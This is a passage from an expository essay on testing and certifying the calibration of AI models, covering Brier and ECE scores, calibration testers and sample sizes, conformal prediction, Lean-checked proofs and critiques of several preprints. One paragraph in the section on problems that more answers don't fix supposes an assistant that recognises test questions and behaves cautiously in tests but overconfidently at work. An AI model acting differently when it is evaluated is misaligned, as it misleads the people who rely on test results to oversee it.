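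The main measure is the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best among the models, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Choosing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

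ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the models with the lowest Brier scores as the best calibrated, but part of the score comes from accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had always stated exactly 82.7%, it would have been perfectly calibrated with a Brier score of about 0.143, which is worse than its actual 0.103. So its confidence carries useful information, but the score doesn't reveal how well calibrated it is.

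The paper reports the standard deviation across the three runs. This measures how much a model's results vary when it answers the same questions again, not how much they would vary with 200 different questions. The difference between 0.103 and 0.105 is too small to rank the models above the volunteer.

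## What a calibration test can and cannot conclude

The company would like a simple answer to whether its assistant is calibrated. A measured ECE doesn't settle this, because even a perfectly calibrated assistant scores above zero on a sample. The calibration tester that Hu and colleagues define does give a yes or a no. Its user first chooses a distance ε, then supplies n independent answers with their scores and labels. The tester must meet two conditions:

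- If the assistant is perfectly calibrated, it returns "yes" with probability at least 2/3.
- If the assistant's distance from calibration is ε or more, it returns "no" with probability at least 2/3.

The definition allows either verdict for an assistant whose distance from perfect calibration is between 0 and ε. With ε = 0.1, a tester may accept or reject an assistant at distance 0.05. A "yes" is therefore evidence that the distance is below 0.1, which is weaker than evidence of perfect calibration.

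An error rate of one in three is high, but the company can lower it by running the tester on several separate samples and taking the majority verdict. If each run is right with probability 2/3, the majority of 9 runs is right about 86% of the time, and the majority of 25 runs about 96%. Each run needs fresh answers, so 25 runs need 25 times as many. Repetition doesn't help with the cases in between. If the tester accepts an assistant at distance 0.05 half the time, the majority verdict will also accept it half the time.

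### Distance from calibration

The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the scores that would make the assistant perfectly calibrated. In world B from earlier, half the answers had a score of 0.9, but only 70% of those were right. Lowering those scores to 0.7 would make the assistant perfectly calibrated, and the average change over all answers would be 0.1. No smaller change would work, because calibrated scores must average the same as the accuracy, and here the scores average 0.75 while the accuracy is 0.65. In general, the distance is at least the gap between average score and accuracy, and at most the ECE.

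A tester sees scores and labels but not the questions, so Hu and colleagues use a version called the lower distance. Each pair (v, y) gets a replacement score u, and

lower distance = min E|u − v|,

where the minimum covers every way of assigning u that makes it calibrated and leaves the pairs (v, y) unchanged. The result can be below the true distance, because the best replacement scores may not correspond to any rule for scoring questions.

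In practice the tester computes the sample's smooth calibration error, which is within a constant factor of the lower distance, and returns "no" if that error is too large. The calculation limits how much the weights can differ between any two scores, which for 1,500 answers means about 1.1 million pairs. Hu and colleagues show that once the scores are sorted, checking the 1,499 neighbouring pairs is enough. Their algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of answers.

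A small distance from calibration does not guarantee good decisions. An assistant might give a score of 0.76 to a quarter of its answers, all wrong, and 0.74 to the rest, all right. Changing every score to 0.75 would make it calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But an employee who relies only on answers scored 0.75 or higher would rely on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example.

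The ECE in this example is 0.385, which reveals the problem, but in general nobody can estimate ECE reliably from a sample. Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise called Cutoff Calibration Error. For each range of scores, the gap between the average score and the share of right answers is multiplied by the share of all answers in that range, and the largest result is the error. In the example this is 0.195. Researchers can estimate it well from a sample, and a low value guarantees that simple cutoff rules work nearly as well as they could. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) each propose another measure with the same two advantages, so researchers have not yet settled on one.

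### How small an error a sample can reveal

No real assistant is perfectly calibrated, so the company would probably prefer a tolerant tester, which accepts small errors. It must return "yes" at distance ε₂ or less and "no" at distance ε₁ or more, again with probability at least 2/3. The method based on smooth calibration error works when ε₁ is at least four times ε₂, for example 0.08 and 0.02. Hu and colleagues have a slower algorithm for thresholds closer together.

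The sample size limits how close the thresholds can be, whatever the algorithm. For example, suppose two assistants give every answer a score of 0.55. One is right 55% of the time and is calibrated, while the other is right 50% of the time and is at distance 0.05 from calibration. Telling them apart is the same problem as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time. The share of heads in n tosses typically varies by about 0.5/√n, which hides any much smaller difference. To identify either assistant correctly 95% of the time, the company would need about 1,100 marked answers. If their accuracies differed by one percentage point, it would need about 27,000.

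The smallest detectable distance therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many answers. Hu and colleagues give testers that match this limit up to a constant factor, and they prove that tests based on some common variants of ECE need at least on the order of ε^(−2.5) answers instead of ε^(−2).

### Curves that oscillate

Lee and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result for ECE itself. Suppose we know only that the miscalibration curve, the difference between true accuracy and score at each score, is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Then no test can reliably detect an ECE of 0.1, however large the sample. If a test raises a false alarm on at most 5% of calibrated assistants, there are assistants with an ECE of 0.1 that it misses about 95% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

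The reason is that the curve can oscillate too fast for any sample to reveal. Suppose an assistant's scores have many decimal places and lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and divide that range into a billion slots. In each slot, the assistant's accuracy is either 10 percentage points above its score or 10 points below, decided by a coin toss. Its ECE is 0.1. But 1,500 answers will almost certainly fall into 1,500 different slots, and a single answer from a slot can't show which way the coin landed. The two possibilities average out to the score, so the labels look like those of a calibrated assistant. A larger sample would hit some slots twice, but narrower slots would make that unlikely again. Steep slopes between neighbouring slots would make the curve continuous without changing the argument.

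This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, because such an assistant is extremely close to calibrated by their measure. Tiny changes to its scores would let neighbouring errors cancel.

Real assistants probably don't behave like this, so it is reasonable to assume some smoothness. A common assumption is that the curve is Lipschitz, meaning the gap changes by at most L times the change in score. With L = 1, the gaps at 0.80 and 0.81 differ by at most 0.01. For right-or-wrong labels, the smallest detectable ECE then shrinks as n^(−2/5). Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, achieves this rate if the scores are spread fairly evenly. It uses about n^(2/5) bins, or 39 for 10,000 answers. Smoother curves need fewer bins. The curve's smoothness is usually unknown, so an adaptive version tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among these tests.

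Miscalibration is harder to detect if a predictor gives a probability to each of several possible answers and the test checks all of those probabilities. With ten possible answers, the smallest detectable error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/13), so halving it takes about 90 times as much data.

### When a test finds nothing

T-Cal needs the smoothness assumption to detect miscalibration, but not to limit false alarms. So the company has to consider whether the curve was smooth enough only when an assistant passes the test.

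Lee and colleagues say that a pass means only that there is no statistically significant evidence of miscalibration. They suggest using the predictor as if it were calibrated until such evidence appears. How sensible this is depends on how likely the test was to detect miscalibration. Suppose the company marks 50 answers with a score of 0.8, and rejects the assistant if 34 or fewer, or 46 or more, are right. This gives a false-alarm rate just under 5%. An assistant that gets only 70% of such answers right would still pass 57% of the time. With 500 answers, a similar test would almost always reject it. A paper that reports a pass should also report how large an error the test could have detected.

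A rejection doesn't show that the error is large. Lee and colleagues tested image classifiers after adjusting their scores with various methods. With 40,000 test images, they rejected one version whose ECE was only 0.46%. The test results also don't always follow the order of the ECEs. For one network, a version with an ECE of 1.84% passed while another with 1.57% failed. The second version gave only a limited set of scores, so they used a different test for it, but sampling noise can also change which of two such small ECEs is lower.

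### Computing the distance exactly

Calculating the distance from calibration can be hard even with complete information instead of a sample. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows this for a finite set of possible inputs with yes-or-no labels. The algorithm receives a table that lists each input's frequency, its probability of a "yes" label and the predictor's score. It must find the true distance from calibration, not the lower distance that Hu and colleagues test.

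A perfectly calibrated predictor divides the inputs into groups and gives every input in a group the group's average label as its score. The task is to find the grouping that changes the original scores least. Ten inputs can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion.

Qiao gives an efficient algorithm for the case where every input is equally likely and every input has a fixed label. Inputs with the same label are then interchangeable, so the algorithm can keep them in order of score and consider far fewer groupings. Its running time grows as the fourth power of the number of inputs. If only one of these conditions holds, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every large case efficiently unless P = NP.

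In the earlier example of 200 standard questions, a small change is enough to rule out Qiao's fast algorithm. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the labels are fixed, and the algorithm applies if every question counts equally. It no longer applies if the company weights the questions by last year's log, and the general problem is NP-hard. The company could still approximate the distance, or calculate the ECE, which remains easy.

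The number of possible inputs, N, matters when only a sample is available instead of the full table. Qiao's algorithm for this version can draw labelled inputs and look up the predictor's score on any input. It needs at least on the order of √N/ε samples to estimate the distance to within ε. For a trillion possible questions and ε = 0.1, that is about ten million samples, ignoring constant factors. About 1/ε³ samples are enough to avoid overestimating the distance, regardless of N. N also doesn't affect Hu and colleagues' tester, which is a strong practical reason to use the lower distance.

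### The Verification Tax

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a single-author preprint from April, argues that better models are harder to audit. The main result concerns how accurately anyone can estimate ECE from m labelled answers. If the miscalibration curve is Lipschitz with constant L, and ε now stands for the model's error rate, Wang claims that the best achievable accuracy is about

(Lε/m)^(1/3).

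The formula comes from a trade-off in the number of bins, B. Wide bins can hide an error of up to about L/B, while narrow bins add noise of about √(εB/m). The two are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), where each is (Lε/m)^(1/3), so binning can achieve an error of about that size. To prove that no other method does better, Wang has to assume that the scores cluster near 1 − ε, and the resulting bound is weaker by a power of log m. Wang conjectures that this extra factor is unnecessary.

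A better model is "harder to audit" in the sense that the uncertainty is larger relative to its error rate, even though the formula gives a smaller value. If the error rate falls from 16% to 2%, a factor of eight, the limit on accuracy only halves. With L = 1, making the uncertainty as small as the error rate takes about 39 labels at 16% and 2,500 at 2%.

Wang calls the value of the formula a "verification floor" and says that papers should treat smaller differences as ties. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, the text gives a floor of about 0.028, using an error rate of 0.16 and L of about 1.4. The formula actually gives

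(1.4 × 0.16 / 14,042)^(1/3) ≈ 0.025.

One of Wang's tables also gives 0.025 for this model, and another gives 0.026 because it uses a different estimate of L. The difference is small here, but the estimates of L are unreliable, and for a second model the two tables give 2.45 and 5.00. A bigger problem is that the theorem leaves out a constant factor, which Wang sets to 1. The real floor could be several times higher or lower, so 0.025 is only a rough guide.

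The preprint applies the floor to 11 benchmarks, with L = 1, and concludes that the typical improvements claimed on seven of them are too small to verify. But benchmarks usually report accuracy, which is easier to measure than calibration. Wang's separate formula for accuracy, 2√(ε(1 − ε)/n), leads to quite different conclusions. The last column below shows its results for four of the seven benchmarks.

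| Benchmark | Questions | Typical improvement | Calibration floor | Accuracy floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, one subject | 250 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.112 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.015 |

For six of the seven benchmarks, the middle of the typical range is above the accuracy floor, and the exception is a single MMLU subject. Wang makes the same comparison when ranking three models on individual subjects. The models scored 92%, 93% and 96% on high-school psychology, and Wang dismisses the differences as noise because the calibration floor is 0.104. But the ranking changed in only 2% of Wang's resamples.

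Wang also claims that a model's evaluation of itself provides "exactly zero information" about its calibration unless someone supplies labels. The proof uses two worlds that, like A and B, differ only in accuracy. The general point is right, but the claimed minimum error of 1/2 is wrong. In Wang's second world, accuracy exceeds the score by 1, which is impossible unless the score is 0. If an assistant always gives a score of 0.8, its ECE must lie between 0 and 0.8, so an estimate of 0.4 is never off by more than 0.4.

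The preprint extends the claim to language models that judge other models' answers. This goes too far, because a judge that grades most answers correctly is in effect supplying labels. If the company knows that a judge grades 95% of answers correctly, the judge's mistakes can shift the ECE by at most 0.05. But the company needs correct labels on similar questions to establish the 95% figure.

The proofs need independent checking before anyone relies on them. The reference list also gives reason for caution, since it wrongly names two people as co-authors of Hu and colleagues' paper. Still, a cube-root rate for estimating ECE is compatible with the faster rates above, because it applies to a different task.

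| Result | Task | Measure | Limit shrinks as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Detect miscalibration | Lower distance | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Lee and colleagues | Detect miscalibration | ECE, Lipschitz curve | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as much |
| Wang | Estimate its size | ECE, Lipschitz curve | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |

Detecting an error is easier than measuring its size. The lower distance is easier to test than ECE because it is insensitive to rapid oscillations.

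### Problems that more answers don't fix

All these rates assume that the sample consists of independent, correctly labeled cases from the distribution of interest, and that nobody used those cases to build or adjust the predictor. When one of these assumptions fails, a larger sample can give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The questions may change after the test. Wang's measurements of Llama-3.1-405B, an older open model from Meta, show how much this can matter.

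| Benchmark | Questions | Share right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 867 | 94.6% | 0.047 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 14,042 | 84.0% | 0.118 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 76.6% | 0.195 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the three benchmarks was its accuracy plus the ECE, or about 99%, 96% and 96%. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from the first benchmark to the last, but confidence fell by only about 3. Someone who tested the model on school science and then used it on questions about misconceptions would have found a calibration error four times as large. Testing it on a million more science questions would not have revealed this. These are three separate benchmarks, not one group of users whose questions changed over time, but the calibration claim fails in the same way in both cases.

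Using one test set repeatedly causes a different problem. Suppose the company tries 20 ways of adjusting its assistant's scores, all of them bad, and each has a 10% chance of passing the test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. A larger test set lowers the 10%, but the company can also try more adjustments. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by splitting each set of images, using one part to adjust the scores and the other to test them. Leaked questions are harder to deal with, because an assistant that saw the test questions in training may get them right for that reason alone, and adding more leaked questions doesn't correct the error.

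Dependent cases provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent cases. Suppose 10,000 questions all depend on one expense rule, and the assistant is 80% confident that it has the current version. Its answers will be almost all correct or almost all incorrect. Either result is little evidence about whether 80% was a reasonable confidence, because the company has effectively observed one case. To test calibration, it needs questions about many different rules.

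Labels can be wrong in ways that sampling theory doesn't detect. In Wang's results, Llama-4-Maverick answers 701 WinoGrande questions and gets all of them wrong, with an ECE of 0.958. Each question has two options, so guessing would get about half of them right. The likely explanation is a fault in how the program read or marked the answers, yet the preprint includes the result in its table of calibration errors. A confidence interval around 0.958 would be narrow and would not reveal the fault.

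Finally, an assistant that can recognise test questions, perhaps because they are neater than the ones staff write, might be cautious in the test and overconfident at work. The results would then describe only its behaviour in tests, however many questions the sample contained. The company can reduce this risk by marking a random selection of answers the assistant has already given staff, which also keeps the sample close to the questions they currently ask.

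## Theorems that bound what is measured

Some results about AI systems combine a proof with a measurement. Statisticians prove that a procedure rarely gives a wrong answer, and engineers then run it on labeled cases and report the output. The 3/n upper limit on a failure rate is a simple example. The formula is a theorem, but it gives no limit for a particular program until someone runs the tests.

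For calibration, the company could use such a result to claim that every gap between score and accuracy is at most 0.055, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. This is a much stronger claim than a measured ECE, but it depends on assumptions, usually that the marked answers are to questions drawn independently from those staff ask.

### A margin for every bin at once

Suppose the company sorts the assistant's answers into B bins by score, with boundaries it chose before marking any answers, and then marks m answers in each bin. Let π be the true share of right answers in a bin and ȳ the share in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages, limits the chance that the two differ by more than t:

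P(|ȳ − π| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

The chance that at least one of the B bins is off by more than t is at most B times this. Setting that total equal to α and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2B/α) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − α, every bin's true share is therefore within t of its measured share. For ten bins with 1,000 answers each and α = 0.05, t is √(5.99/2,000), or about 0.055. With 100 such bins, t rises only to 0.064, but the company has to mark 100,000 answers instead of 10,000.

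The company can replace each score with the measured share of correct answers in its bin. If 84% of the sampled answers in the top bin are right, the assistant gives 0.84 to every answer in that bin. With 95% confidence, the new scores are all within 0.055 of their bins' true accuracy, so the ECE is at most 0.055. This guarantee doesn't cover the old scores, which may be too high for some answers in a bin and too low for others.

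Gupta and colleagues use a bound that takes account of how much the labels vary. With ten bins of 1,000 answers, it gives a margin of about 0.030 for a bin where 99% of the sampled answers are right and 0.076 where half are. To avoid bins with very few answers, they use part of the marked sample to choose the bin boundaries and the rest to estimate the share of right answers in each bin.

These formulas assume that the company decides in advance how many answers to mark. If it keeps marking until the results look good, they no longer apply. Gupta and colleagues have another bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously, but its margin is wider. At 1,000 answers per bin and 80% accuracy, the margin is about 0.16, compared with 0.064 for a fixed sample size. They describe the widening as small, which is true only of how the margin shrinks in large samples.

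### Scores that fill an interval

Binning works because many answers end up with the same score. Gupta and colleagues prove that if scores can take any value in an interval, no procedure can guarantee good calibration for every possible distribution. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose a procedure guarantees, for every distribution, that a score is within ε of the accuracy with probability at least 1 − α. The range from ε below the score to ε above it is then a confidence interval for the accuracy at that score.
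2. Suppose also that no two answers ever have the same score. The sample then contains at most one label for each score. It can't distinguish a world where every answer is right with probability one half from a world where the answers at each score are either always right or always wrong, in no regular pattern.
3. In the second world, the accuracy at a score is the same number as the label, 0 or 1. The interval must therefore contain the label with probability at least 1 − α. Because the samples look the same, this must also hold in the first world.
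4. In the first world the label is a coin toss. An interval that nearly always contains the result must usually contain both 0 and 1, so it is very wide.

Gupta and colleagues show that the average width is at least 0.5 − α for some distribution. At 95% confidence, this minimum is 0.45, so ε is at least 0.225 however many answers the company marks. The same weakness is why no test can detect the rapidly oscillating curves.

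The result applies to temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues used on image classifiers. This method divides raw scores by a single number. Two answers with different scores before the adjustment still have different scores afterwards, so the method never pools them. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method with this property can have an assumption-free guarantee. Platt scaling and beta calibration, two other popular methods, have the same limitation.

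Temperature scaling may still work well. Guo and colleagues measured a large improvement on the data they tested, but no theorem extends that result to every distribution. The company could apply temperature scaling first and then bin the adjusted scores using fresh data to get a guarantee for the binned scores.

An assistant that states its confidence in whole percentages can give at most 101 different scores, so a guarantee is possible without further binning. The same is true in principle of any program, because a computer can store only finitely many numbers, but the guarantee's margin depends on how many marked answers share each score.

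Another solution is to make the system smoother. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adds small random changes to a classifier's scores, which limits how fast the accuracy can change with the score. This guarantees a smoothness condition that other methods have to assume. Bounding the calibration error to within about 0.02 still takes around ten million samples. Ten equal bins would need about 75,000 for the same margin, but the bound would apply only to the coarser binned scores.

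### When someone alters the inputs

A small change to an input can make a classifier much more or less confident without changing its answer. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calculates the worst Brier score that such changes could cause on a fixed set of cases. The calculation needs a guarantee for each case that the answer stays the same under every change up to a given size, and lower and upper limits on the confidence. The score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest.

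Take ten answers with a confidence of 0.8, of which eight are right. Their Brier score is 0.16. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst score is

0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.234.

This limit covers only those ten cases. *CalCErt* (2026), which studies medical image classifiers, also deals with sampling error. It bounds the gap in each bin by combining the measured gap, a Hoeffding-type inequality, and a limit on how much the confidence can change. The paper reports usable bounds in experiments on 220 combinations of task, perturbation and model.

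Both methods assume that someone can measure the size of a change. This is easy for pixel brightness but much harder for questions to the company's assistant, because changing one word of a question can change the right answer.

### Split conformal prediction

Unlike calibration guarantees, guarantees about sets of possible answers don't require repeated scores. The usual way to get them is split conformal prediction. Suppose the assistant also estimates how many days a payment will take to arrive, and the company wants a range that contains the true number 90% of the time, so α = 0.1.

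1. Set aside n past payments that nobody used to build the assistant. Here n = 99.
2. Give each payment a nonconformity score, which is larger the worse the prediction was. Here it is the error in days.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new payment, report every number of days whose score would be no larger than the threshold.

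If the 90th smallest error is 3 days and the assistant estimates 10 days for a new payment, the range is 7 to 13 days.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the condition that every reordering of the cases has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it.

If no two of the 100 errors (the new payment's and the other 99) are equal, then by exchangeability the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves this equivalence as a separate lemma, since the threshold is computed from the other 99 errors alone. The probability that the new error is within the threshold is therefore 90/100.

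For other values of n and α, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise the coverage above the upper limit, but they can't reduce it below 1 − α. With fewer than nine past payments, k exceeds n, so the threshold is infinite and the range includes any number of days.

The proof holds regardless of how good the assistant is. Poor estimates lead to large errors in the sample, which make the ranges wider.

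### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new payments. The company has only one sample of 99 payments, and the threshold it sets from that sample might be too low or too high. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of coverage for a fixed calibration sample, which is Beta(90, 10) in this case. The mean is 90%, but the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 83% to 95%, and about 6% of samples give coverage below 85%. With 999 payments, the middle 95% would run from about 88% to 92%.

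The share of a finite batch of new payments that fall within their ranges varies more, because the batch is also a sample. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of this share, which helps engineers choose the calibration sample size in advance.

Average coverage can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 80% of payments are domestic, and the ranges contain the right number for all of these but for only half of the foreign ones. The overall coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, as the theorem guarantees. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) warns about this problem in population surveys. The company could calculate a separate threshold for foreign payments, but this requires at least nine past foreign payments and preferably many more. It can't calculate a separate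 threshold for each individual payment.

Coverage is also different from calibration. If the assistant writes "99% confident" beside every estimate, split conformal prediction does not change that number, even if it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated assistant can still have uninformative prediction sets. Gupta and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions whose answers are like fair coin tosses. A confidence of 0.5 on every question is perfectly calibrated, but a prediction set with 90% coverage must list both answers at least 80% of the time.

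### A reliability certificate for language models

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies the method to language models without looking inside them. The procedure samples ten answers to the same question from a model, groups matching answers and ranks the groups by size. The nonconformity score is the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 when the most frequent answer is right. A threshold of 2 means that the prediction set for a new question contains the two most frequent answers.

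Mouzouni also defines a "reliability level", the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is right, divided by n + 1. The table gives results for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with a target coverage of 90%. The last column shows the share of test questions the model got wrong in all 20 attempts.

| Benchmark | Coverage of the sets | Most frequent answer right | Reliability level | Never answered correctly |
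|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| MMLU | 83.8% | 79.8% | 83.4% | 15.2% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 79.2% | 76.8% | 75.4% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.7% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 26.8% |

Coverage misses the target on three of the five benchmarks, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. If a model never produces the right answer to a question, no set of its answers can contain it, and that question's nonconformity score is infinite. When this happens for more than about 10% of the calibration questions, the threshold is infinite too, and the theorem requires a set containing every possible answer. The experiments used sets of at most two answers, so the guarantee did not apply.

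Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to the model's abilities and points out that coverage exceeds 96% on the questions GPT-4.1 could solve. But "could solve" means at least one of its 20 attempts was right, so this figure leaves out most of the failures. Mouzouni acknowledges that the figure is available only after the test and can't guide deployment decisions.

The preprint also claims that coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). That part of the theorem requires scores without ties, but here the scores are whole numbers, and most of them are 1. For the 500 calibration questions from GSM8K, the claim would put coverage between 90% and 90.2%, but the measured coverage was 95.6%. The error is harmless to users, who get more coverage than promised, but the abstract is wrong to call the result "exact".

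A more serious problem is that Mouzouni calls the reliability level a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer is right. The coverage theorem requires α to be fixed in advance, but the reliability level is calculated from the calibration results. It is the sample accuracy with a slightly larger denominator. Averaged over many samples, it is slightly below the true accuracy, but in a single sample it can easily be above it. In the table, it is higher than the accuracy on the test questions for both MMLU and HumanEval. A 95% lower confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality would be about 5 percentage points below the sample accuracy for 500 questions, and about 14 points below it for the 82 used with HumanEval.

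The 83.8% coverage reported for GPT-4.1 on MMLU also needs checking. A second table gives 98.0% with the same settings, and the average over 100 random splits of the data is 97.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. All the tests used single questions and answers, so they provide no evidence about agents that carry out long tasks, even though the title refers to AI agents.

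### Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Lean is the one mathematicians use most, and researchers have started to use it for statistics. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes a proof of Hoeffding's inequality, the main step in deriving the 0.055 margin. *AI4SLT* (2026) presents a library of more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas for statistical learning theory.

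Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, mentions another library, StatLean, that covers conformal prediction. StatLean also contains 44 axioms, most of them standard results stated without proof. A theorem that uses one of these axioms is only as reliable as the axiom, so a reader should use Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on.

Lean certifies only that a theorem's conclusion follows from its hypotheses. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on one hypothesis, exchangeability. The paper studies decisions made in several stages, where each threshold is calibrated only on cases that passed the earlier thresholds. Reusing the same calibration cases at every stage can break exchangeability even when the population hasn't changed, because the case that sets the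 first threshold always passes it, while a new case may not. In one example, with 40 calibration cases and two stages that should each pass half the cases, the probability of passing both is 10/41, just below the target of one quarter.

The loss can be much larger if the engineer also uses the earlier cases to adjust the scores for the next stage. In the worst case, if the engineer reuses every case, only an infinite threshold is valid. Yang and colleagues use fresh cases at each stage and prove that the coverage guarantee then holds.

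They checked parts of this theory in Lean, but state that "The paper is not fully formally verified." For the main coverage theorem, Lean checks the algebra that combines the stages. The Lean proof assumes, as a named hypothesis, that fresh cases remain exchangeable with a new case after selection, which is proved only on paper. Their check confirms that none of the 78 listed Lean results has an unfinished proof, but, as they point out, it can't confirm that the Lean statements match those in the paper.

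Such a mismatch can matter a great deal. Coretto's example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, announced in September 2026 with a Lean proof, where critics argued that the Lean theorem proves less than the paper claims.

Lean's main benefit for statistics may be that it exposes hidden conditions. Coretto wrote Lean proofs of five classical results and found that they used 32 mathematical conditions. The original sources stated 22 of these and relied on nine without stating them. The last was a gap in a standard proof, which applied the law of large numbers where the usual version doesn't apply. Lean would also reject a proof of Mouzouni's upper limit on coverage that left out the condition that scores have no ties. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* omits the same condition from its short proof of the coverage theorem, although the lower limit it needs is still correct.

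Lean can't check whether the hypotheses are true of a real system. If the company's bank has just changed its procedures, the next payment may not be exchangeable with the 99 in the sample, and the ranges could be wrong far more than 10% of the time.

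## How papers should label proved and measured results

Soni's paper on Antahkarana includes most of the kinds of evidence a paper on AI agents can have: exhaustive searches of small models, checks on sampled inputs, attack tests, a calibration figure and timings on real hardware. Soni usually makes clear which kind of evidence supports each result. But some of these distinctions are missing from the abstract, the results table and the conclusion, which people are most likely to read.

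Soni adds features to the software one release at a time. Each release must pass a "release gate", a set of automatic tests written before the feature, and keep the invariants of earlier releases. The results table groups the invariants into seven families.

| Invariants | Subject | States | Broken models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV-1 to INV-6 | Permission to act, policy changes, audit log | 291 | 3 |
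| INV-7 to INV-10 | Memory | 273 | 4 |
| INV-11 to INV-15 | Planning and tool use | 273 | 5 |
| INV-16 to INV-21 | Confidence, abstention, signatures | "property" | 6 |
| INV-33 to INV-37 | Running many agents at once | 148 | 15 |
| INV-38 to INV-42 | Self-improvement | 72 | 5 |
| INV-43 | Where the software may send what it has learned | 8 | 2 |

Every figure comes from Soni's own test suite. Soni acknowledges this and has published the code, so anyone can rerun the searches.

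"Property" is a good label for the family that programs check partly on sampled inputs. Soni explains that this family has no state count because it concerns a probability distribution and a signature scheme rather than a small transition system.

### Where the distinctions disappear

In the conclusion, Soni describes all six families added after the first as "machine-checked", including the one marked "property". The last column of the results table lists "holds" for all seven. Someone who reads only these parts would think a program had searched every state in each case.

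The table also gives 291 states for INV-1 to INV-6, but the text reports a search only for INV-1, INV-4 and INV-5. These require that every action has a token, that an agent stops once its supervisor pauses it, and that a token works only once. Soni presumably has other evidence for the other three. It is hard to be sure which invariants those are, because an earlier list of six "standing invariants" is numbered differently. The sixth item on that list requires developers to write the tests before the code, which no search of the software's states could check.

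The paper covers 32 invariants. The numbering runs to INV-43 because Soni reserves 11 numbers for components outside its scope. According to the text, 23 of the 32 hold in every case of a small model, six have checks that rely partly on sampling, and the evidence for the other three is unclear. Stating these counts in the conclusion would have prevented most of the confusion.

The 72 "states" in the self-improvement family are really the possible inputs to a gate that accepts or rejects a proposed change. Checking them all proves that the gate never accepts a forbidden combination, but it can't find a fault that appears only after two accepted changes, because it doesn't search through sequences of steps. The figure of 148 seems to combine several separate searches, since Soni writes that each of the five invariants has its own grid of cases.

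In the abstract of the first version, Soni reports checking the permission rule against "one million recorded execution traces" (lists of the steps a program took). In the body, Soni calls these traces "synthetic but legal". Recorded traces could reveal that the running software does something the model forbids, but traces generated to be legal can't. A correct model should accept all of the generated traces, so they mainly show that the check doesn't raise false alarms. The mistake may be innocent, because Soni's procedure is designed for recorded traces and the text describes it that way just before giving the result.

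Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, displays a garbled copy of Soni's abstract, in which the search covers "the one million recorded reachable state space of a bounded model". This makes the bounded model's state space look more than 3,000 times larger than it is. Soni may not have been involved in the change, but the original abstract made the error easier by giving the number of traces and not the number of states.

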